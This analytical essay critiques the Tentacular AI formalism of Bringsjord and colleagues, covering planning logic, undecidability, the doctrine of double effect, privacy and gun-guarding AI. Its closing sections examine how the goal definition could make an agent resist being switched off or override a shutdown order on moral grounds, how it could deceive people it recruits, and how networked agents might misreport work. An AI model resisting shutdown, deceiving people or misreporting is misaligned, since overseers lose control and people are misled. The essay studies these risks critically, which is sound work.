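The authors present only "some of the formulae", and the gaps are mostly in the home agent's half. Most importantly, the formulae don't include what the home agent can't do, so the proof that it needs help doesn't appear. Also missing are the calendar information and the home agent's belief that it has the duty in f6, which $I_{14}$ requires. Nothing connects "$j$ shops" in f8 with "$j$ shops today" in f7. No printed rule takes the home agent from hearing about a storm to believing there is one. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) later took up that problem in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent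 environments*, which considers how an agent should weigh what several other agents have told it, some of it second-hand.

Once the gaps are filled, the 2018 wording of $I_{13}$ again causes a problem. It implies that the supplies are in stock as soon as the home agent intends them to be, so nobody needs to go shopping. The 2017 wording prevents this.

Even then, the home agent in the paper's main example doesn't meet the paper's own definition of a TAI agent, which requires it to declare that no plan involving only itself would achieve the goal. The home agent believes that its request will lead the car agent to recommend shopping, and that the recommendation will lead $j$ to shop. It therefore believes it can achieve the goal with a single action of its own, asking the car agent, so it can't honestly make that declaration.

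This will happen whenever an agent recruits others by talking to them and can predict how they will respond, so an agent that understands others better will count as needing them less. A better definition would count an agent as involved in a plan if the plan's success depends on anything that agent does, whether or not the action is on the list.

### Can an agent prove that it needs help?

Even with that repair, the first step is demanding. Suppose the home agent can only play messages and switch lights on and off, and nobody is home. To prove that it can't get the cup onto the saucer alone, it needs to know that these are its only abilities, that neither can move a cup, and that nothing else will move this one. A list of an agent's abilities doesn't establish that it has no others. The usual remedy is to add an assumption that anything not on the list is impossible.

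With that assumption, the proof is manageable. The agent shows that whatever it does, the cup will not be on the saucer. Any plan of its own then either contradicts $\Gamma(t)$, in which case it isn't a consistent plan, or leaves the goal unmet. (This relies on closing the loophole about joint consistency.)

It is much harder for an agent to work out that it needs others when it can't prove that its own actions will fail, only that they aren't guaranteed to succeed. Suppose it could play a message loudly enough that a neighbour might come round. There is no proof that the neighbour will come, so playing the message isn't a plan that satisfies the goal. But to establish that, the agent has to show that no proof exists, and no program can do this in every case. The goal could be any statement of first-order logic, written in symbols that appear nowhere else in $\Gamma(t)$. No action affects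 such a goal, so a plan satisfies it only if the statement is provable outright. A program that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore determine whether any first-order statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that planning with the knowledge of several agents can be undecidable even without first-order quantifiers.

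Consistency raises the same difficulty. A search may find a contradiction, but in general no search can confirm that there isn't one. Bringsjord and colleagues also want agents to use powerful axiom systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that contains that much arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, can't prove its own consistency. An agent reasoning only from such a $\Gamma(t)$ could therefore never prove any plan consistent. It could show at most that the plan adds no new contradiction.

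The expression $\rho \to g$ abbreviates a claim about what $\Gamma(t)$ proves, but both declarations put it inside DCEC, which has no symbol for provability. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord faced this problem in 2017. Their definition of the doctrine of double effect also mentions provability, so they left it outside DCEC. They conceded that it could be difficult to derive, for example, that one agent knows that another knows that an action satisfies the doctrine. "One has to be careful when including a provability predicate," they wrote. The 2018 definitions include the same kind of claim without further comment.

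Care is needed because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a theory with enough arithmetic proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$", then it already proves $\varphi$. So an agent that assumes, for every statement, that the statement is true if the agent can prove it will be able to prove everything, including contradictions. The assumption is appealing because it lets the agent infer "this plan will work" from "I can prove that this plan works". The problem looks fixable, since logicians know how to reason about provability without this assumption. Reading the arrow as the "if" of first-order logic doesn't help, because "if A then B" is then true whenever A is false, so a plan that nobody carries out would achieve every goal.

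The best reply to these objections is that D2 requires success only on important instances, and a home agent with two abilities and one cup is an easy case. This is a good reply about ability, but the definitions also make the proof a condition for getting help, so an agent stuck on a hard case would search forever and never ask anyone. People often ask for help without proving that they need it. An agent that looked for its own plan until a deadline and then turned to others would lose the guarantee that it needs help, but it would be far more useful in an emergency.

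### Other planners

Most planning software avoids these difficulties by using a simpler language. In PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard since 1998, you describe each action by what must be true beforehand and what it changes. In the basic version, with a fixed list of objects and $n$ facts that can each be true or false, there are at most $2^n$ states. A planner can in principle search all of them and so establish that no plan exists, which is what a TAI agent needs to do first.

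Bringsjord and colleagues object that PDDL and its later versions are extensional, so using them to represent beliefs leads to the kind of error that wrongly implied the detective believed Moe was guilty. MA-PDDL, an extension from 2012, handles several agents with different actions and goals, but is not designed to change what those agents believe.

They see more in common with "social planning", which Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg developed in *Social Planning for Trusted Autonomy* for agents that have to coordinate with others. Its goals can be states of the world, beliefs in other agents' minds, or a mixture. *Social planning for social HRI*, an earlier summary by Sonenberg, Miller and colleagues (2016), stresses that other agents' mental states can affect how an agent's own actions turn out. This is close to TAI's account of other minds. According to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's team,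 social planning differs from TAI in using a simplified propositional logic. TAI can also express goals about an unlimited range of things, or about numbers of them.

The simplification is meant to reduce the computation needed to reason about knowledge. *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (2024) summarises how hard such reasoning is. With more than one agent, even deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With common knowledge, the worst cases take exponential time. Several researchers have therefore banned "and" and "or" inside the knowledge operators. An ordinary planner can then solve the problem by treating "Ann knows that it is raining" as a single symbol, much as ShadowProver does. Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) automated the conversion of problems with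 nested beliefs into a form that ordinary planners can handle.

You couldn't write f7 in such a language, because f7 has an "or" inside the home agent's knowledge. But the planner could finish its search and report when there is no plan. An agent's own abilities are often few and simple, so a sensible design might use a restricted planner to check whether the agent can manage alone, and save DCEC for reasoning about other agents.

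### What the team built

In the 2018 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues called their implementation "embryonic" and said they were still working on it. They promised to demonstrate TAI in two of their scenarios at the Stockholm workshop that July. The call for papers, EasyChair's *AEGAP 2018* (2018), invited demonstration papers. No account of what the team showed there seems to have appeared, nor any measurements of, for example, how long an agent took to prove that it needed help or how often its plans worked.

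In October 2018, *Toward a Smart City Using Tentacular AI* (Sen, Bringsjord and colleagues) argued that agents in a smart city need models of its inhabitants' minds, and described a scenario that TAI could handle but current systems couldn't handle adequately. RAIR Lab's publication list, which runs to 2022, has no later title that mentions TAI. The lab's web summary uses the present tense to describe what TAI agents do, but reports no system or results.

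RPI's *Projects*, a list of funded joint research by Rensselaer and IBM, has an entry for TAI under 2019, led by Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Talamadupula, and none in later years up to 2026. Bringsjord's 2025 project with IBM is about using large language models to generate planning domain models, which describe the actions a planner can use and their effects. Something like this could help TAI, since somebody has to write down what every device on the network can do, and the 2018 paper assumes that the agent already knows.

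## What would keep such an agent ethical, lawful and under human control?

The 2018 paper has little on this. Bringsjord and colleagues require a TAI agent to certify that its solutions are safe or ethical (D3), and they give every agent a contract. They describe one emergency in which an agent breaks legal prohibitions for a good reason, and in a footnote they suggest two ways to protect privacy. They include no section on risk or misuse and don't discuss how anyone would switch such an agent off. In its web summary, RAIR Lab adds the law to D3 by promising certification of "ethical/legal correctness". The lab's other work gives a better idea of what certification might involve.

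### The carbon monoxide leak

The emergency takes place at night during a blizzard in Berlin, New York. Two parents and their two toddlers are asleep. The parents' phones only let through calls from close family, and there is no landline. A sensor near the basement furnace detects rising carbon monoxide. The TAI agent that runs the house decides that the reading is probably accurate and notifies the nearest firehouse. The alarm doesn't sound because its battery is dead. Then the readings in the bedrooms start to rise too.

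The agent works out that by the time the firefighters arrive, someone may be brain-damaged or dead. It has many ways to wake the parents, but each violates at least one legal prohibition in the household's contracts, which an IBM service has translated into logic. The agent turns on the bedroom television at full volume and flashes a warning to leave the house immediately. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that the moral obligation to save the family overrides the legal prohibitions.

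Hardly anyone would disagree, so this is an easy test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't say which contract forbids turning on a television, and it's hard to imagine a court enforcing one that did. A much more informative test would be a case where the agent's moral reasoning conflicts with a law that most people want it to obey.

To represent the conflict, the authors propose a dialect of DCEC with one operator for legal obligations, $\mathbf{O}_l$, and another for moral ones, $\mathbf{O}_m$. If $w$ means "the parents wake up", the agent $\tau$ has two duties:

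$$\mathbf{O}_m(\tau,t,leak,w) \qquad \mathbf{O}_l(\tau,t,leak,\neg w)$$

The moral and legal duties don't contradict each other, because they use different operators. But the paper gives no formal rule for the override, so it doesn't specify which duty the agent should act on. The rule that turns recognised duties into intentions ($I_{14}$) has only one kind of duty. If it applied to both kinds, the agent would intend to wake the parents and also intend not to. If it applied only to moral duties, the agent would ignore the law unless it had a moral duty to obey.

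A natural fix is to have the agent act on a legal duty unless a moral duty conflicts with it. To use this rule, the agent has to establish that no moral duty conflicts, which again requires showing that something has no proof. No program can do that in every case.

Conflicting duties also break the definition of a goal as anything the agent believes it needs in order to keep its contract. An agent whose contract includes both duties believes that it will violate the contract whatever it does. It therefore believes "if $g$ doesn't hold, I will violate my contract" for every $g$, because an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is. Every statement then becomes a goal, including "the parents stay asleep". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could fix this by giving the agent separate legal and moral contracts.

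In a 2021 paper on AI that guards guns, Bringsjord and colleagues follow a framework from the philosopher Leibniz, in which legal obligations are the "weakest" kind of moral obligation, just below ethical ones in a single hierarchy. This would explain why saving the family takes priority. But the agent also needs to know how much is at stake on each side. If it had promised the toddlers a film and the noise would break a local curfew, the ranking alone would require it to play the film, because the promise is an ethical obligation and the curfew only a legal one.

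The 2021 paper also calls for machines to behave ethically where local laws are "wildly divergent from standard Occidental ethical theories". A TAI agent can act anywhere in the world, and most of the world would not welcome a policy of overriding local law based on Western ethics, even though there are laws that a decent machine should break.

### The doctrine of double effect

The lab's most developed account of when an agent may cause harm is its formal version of the doctrine of double effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a good result, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned this into five conditions in 2017:

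1. The action isn't forbidden.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive threshold $\gamma$.
3. The agent intends only good effects, and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

They left condition 5 out of the formal version, because reasoning about what an agent would prefer in other circumstances is computationally hard.

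They tested the rest on two trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one problem, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1 and the threshold is 0.5, so saving two people by killing one has a net utility of 1, which is above the threshold in both problems. ShadowProver confirmed in a total of 0.57 seconds that both actions also meet the conditions on prohibitions and intentions. The actions differ only on condition 4, which switching the trolley passed (0.49 seconds) and pushing the person failed (0.055 seconds). This matches most people's judgments.

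To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes everything it has been told about the things involved in the harm, and checks whether the good effect still happens. Without the person on the side track, the switch still saves the other two, so that death is a side effect. Without the person to push, nothing stops the trolley. (The printed formula does the reverse, keeping the statements it should delete, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.)

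There is a more worrying slip in the formula for condition 1:

$$\Gamma \nvdash \neg\mathbf{O}(a,t,\sigma,\neg happens(action(a,\alpha),t))$$

This is supposed to mean that the action $\alpha$ isn't forbidden. But it has one negation too many, so it means "there is no proof that $a$ has no duty to refrain from $\alpha$". An action therefore passes if $\Gamma$ is consistent and explicitly forbids it, and fails if $\Gamma$ proves that it isn't forbidden.

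There are two ways to correct it. If you delete the first $\neg$, the agent may do anything that it can't prove is forbidden. If you instead change $\nvdash$ to $\vdash$, it may do only what it can prove is not forbidden. The two versions give different results whenever $\Gamma$ doesn't settle whether an action is forbidden, which for an agent on a planet-wide network would be most of the time. The stricter version suits D3 better, but somebody would have to write down a vast number of permissions before the agent could do much. When Govindarajulu and colleagues restated the condition in words in 2019, they required the agent to believe that the action is not forbidden, which is closer to the stricter version.

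The doctrine doesn't supply the missing override for the carbon monoxide case either. If a contract forbids waking the parents, using the television to wake them fails condition 1. Even without the contract, it may fail condition 4, because the formal version counts any effect with negative utility as bad, however slight. Being jolted awake at night is unpleasant, and it is the means by which the agent saves the parents. The 2019 version allows an agent to use harm as a means if it knows that the harm falls only on itself, which permits self-sacrifice but not waking the parents. A sensible programmer would set the disutility of being woken to zero, or exempt minor harms, but the programmer would then be making the ethical judgment.

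Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge most of the other limits. They specify the duty to save the two people by hand, although they would like the agent to derive it from more basic premises. They assume that someone has supplied the utilities, and their version cannot handle uncertainty, which the carbon monoxide case requires reasoning about throughout.

They also point out that you can't check whether an agent complies with the doctrine unless you know its intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of the cars has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. You couldn't verify a system that reveals only its actions, and if you ask it about its intentions, you have to trust its answer.

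### Parking and privacy

Bringsjord and colleagues' other 2018 scenario is set in midtown Manhattan, where an executive has to park near several offices in one day. Her car reads her calendar and uses her past habits to guess where she intends to park. It then communicates with the cars already parked there to work out when their owners will be back, based on the owners' current locations and their "expressed (and inferable) intentions". It keeps adjusting its plan as the traffic and her agenda change.

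To find the executive a parking space, the car infers where strangers parked nearby are and what they intend to do next. Sen and colleagues consider this kind of knowledge essential, and propose that artificial agents in a smart city must have theories of the minds of its inhabitants. Both papers state in the same footnote that differential privacy, or privacy based on zero-knowledge proofs, "could possibly" resolve the privacy concerns.

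Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's data can affect what a program reveals. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A program $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

This works well for questions about crowds. A city could publish the number of cars that leave a street between two and three o'clock, with a little random noise added, and nobody could tell from the figure whether your car was one of them.

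The executive's car instead needs to predict whether the owner of one particular car will be back by three. The answer depends entirely on that owner, but differential privacy requires it to be nearly the same whatever the owner intends. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a fairly strict setting, a yes-or-no answer can be right at most 52.5% of the time when both possibilities are equally likely, which is barely better than chance. With $\varepsilon = 3$, it can be right 95% of the time, but hardly any privacy remains.

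A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A parked car could use one to prove that its space will be free by three o'clock without revealing where its owner is. This is an improvement, but the time of the owner's return is also private, and a burglar could use it. The footnote cites work by Johannes Gehrke, Edward Lui and Rafael Pass that uses the idea to define a privacy standard for databases stricter than differential privacy. Under that standard, questions about one person are even harder to answer.

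Neither method protects against an agent that already has the data. In the storm example, the home agent learns that the commuter hasn't read any notifications and infers that they don't know about the storm. Adding noise to that data would ruin the inference. Ordinary rules about consent, what an agent may infer, and how long it may keep the result would help more. For example, drivers could choose to post when they are leaving.

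### Guarding guns, and then a city

The agents described in the 2021 paper would need much the same abilities as TAI agents, though the paper never uses that name. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine that an AI had been guarding the rifle used in the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The AI knows what the gun is for and where its owner may use it. When the attacker tries to use it in the parking lot, the AI rules out self-defence and locks the gun. Police officers, whose guns have the same kind of AI, can still fire if the attacker turns to another weapon.

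The authors ran two simulations on a laptop. In one, ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the AI must lock the attacker's gun. In the other, it took three seconds to prove that the AI must not lock an officer's gun, because shooting the attacker would save four officers. The authors call both simulations simple, and neither was connected to a weapon.

The main premise is that an agent must not prevent another human from achieving their goals, unless the doctrine of double effect overrides this. An agent "prevents" someone if it knows what they want and that they intend to do something that will achieve it, knows that its own action will block them, and then takes that action. Elsewhere, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord limit the premise to innocent people. Without that limit, it would also count against locking the attacker's gun. Even with the limit, it forbids far too much. If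 the executive's car works out that another driver is heading for a parking space and takes it first, it meets every part of the definition. A car that knew nothing about the other driver could take the space without breaking the rule, so an agent that understands people better is allowed to do less.

The officers' case also exposes a flaw in the 2017 test for means. If you delete everything about the attacker, there is no attack and the officers are safe, so the attacker's death counts as a side effect and the officers may shoot. That seems right, but the same test would allow an agent to kill a contagious patient to protect a hospital ward, because the ward is also safe if you delete the patient, which makes the patient's death a side effect.

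Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that outlaw manufacturers will make guns with no AI in them. They discuss the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris, where the killers used rifles that had been bought legally in Slovakia, then modified and smuggled into France. They reply that the guarding AI can be outside the weapon, and that if it had been deployed across "a sensor-rich city like Paris", it could have noticed the attackers on their way and stopped them. To do this, they say, the AI should be able to come to know or believe what any human intends, at any time, regarding the use of a weapon.

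This answers the objection by proposing a much bigger system than a gun lock. An AI can't find the few people who intend to use a weapon without forming beliefs about everyone else's intentions. Almost everyone it suspects will be innocent unless it is extraordinarily accurate. If one person in a million is planning an attack, and the AI wrongly suspects one innocent person in ten thousand, it will suspect about a hundred innocent people for every attacker. The paper doesn't discuss false alarms or who would control such a system.

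Another objection is that hackers will remove the AI. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that they would build the ethics into hardware that nobody can change, and concede that the challenge needs a longer discussion. But if nobody can change the hardware, its owners can't correct mistakes in it. For example, if someone had built the 2017 formula for condition 1 into a chip as printed, the chip would still be approving forbidden actions.

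### Premises, people and the off switch

Certification under D3 shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that the premises are true. Under the lab's 2017 rules, an agent knows whatever it perceives, so a faulty carbon monoxide sensor would make it "know" of a leak that doesn't exist. Its proof that it should wake the family would be valid, but two toddlers would end up outside in a blizzard. Anyone who could tamper with the sensor could cause this deliberately. Bringsjord and colleagues note in the scenario that some of the agent's beliefs need a "likelihood factor", and RAIR Lab's *Publication List* includes later papers on ethical reasoning under uncertainty. Likelihoods would help with faulty sensors, but less with tampering, because a competent attacker would make the false readings look likely.

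Premises about duties can also be wrong. In the trolley simulation, the agent has a duty to ensure that neither of the two people is dead at any moment. Taken literally, this is a duty to make them immortal, though it does no harm in a simulation that lasts a few seconds.

The planning definitions treat people much as they treat robots, as agents able to do their part. In the proposal, a TAI agent can recruit others by "leveraging their resources, beliefs, obligations etc." No condition requires that people consent, or that what the agent tells them is true. If the home agent believed that a false story about a sale would send the commuter to the store, telling it would satisfy the goal as well as telling the truth would. Condition 4 of the doctrine of double effect rules out harming people as a means to an end, but not using or deceiving them harmlessly. The agent's contract would need to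 include an explicit duty of honesty.

The definition of a goal can also make staying on one of the agent's goals, even if nobody programs in a desire to survive. Suppose the home agent has to keep the house stocked with water and believes that nobody else will do it. It then believes that it will violate its contract if it is switched off, so by definition staying on becomes a goal. If it can't achieve this alone, it looks for others who can help. You could avoid this by making the contract lapse when the owner switches the agent off, or by adding a duty to obey an order to shut down. But if that duty is legal and a moral duty can override it, the agent could still disobey. In the example of the bedroom television, a parent might wake up, smell nothing (carbon monoxide has no smell) and tell the agent to stop, when the agent has already proved that it should continue. You would want it to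 carry on if the leak were real and obey if the sensor were broken, but it can't tell which is the case.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would probably reply that people can at least find these faults, because they can read the agent's premises and intentions. They made this case against opaque systems in 2017, and in 2021 they asked for a "verifiable, surveyable basis" for decisions to lock a weapon. In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues added that a system making ethical decisions should be able to explain its reasoning in a form people can both check and understand. This is the best argument for their approach, because people can delete a bad premise from a list, but nobody knows how to do that reliably with a neural network. People can still misread a formula, though. Two expert authors and five anonymous referees missed the extra negation in condition 1, and a home agent would have far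 more formulas than their paper does.

In a 2018 chapter, "Are Autonomous-and-Creative Machines Intrinsically Untrustworthy?", Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argued that such machines will tend to be untrustworthy. TAI agents are autonomous, and D5 requires them to be creative, so this concern applies to them.

### Networked agents in 2026

Agents with some of this reach are now on sale, but without the proofs. Most are built on language models, and they can browse the web, send email or buy things through accounts that the user connects. Requiring the user to connect accounts is a simple safeguard that TAI lacks. The TAI definitions are based on what an agent can do, which includes using a stranger's camera that still has its factory password, so the agent's contract would have to forbid this.

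Formal reasoning might help more with bad influences. A TAI agent wouldn't start cheating just because it saw another agent cheat, since that doesn't change its duties or its rules of proof. But it depends on the agents it recruits. On today's networks, many of those would be built on language models, whose reports come with no proof. The home agent might prove that its plan works if the city's agents clear the road, but those agents might report the road clear without sending a plough.
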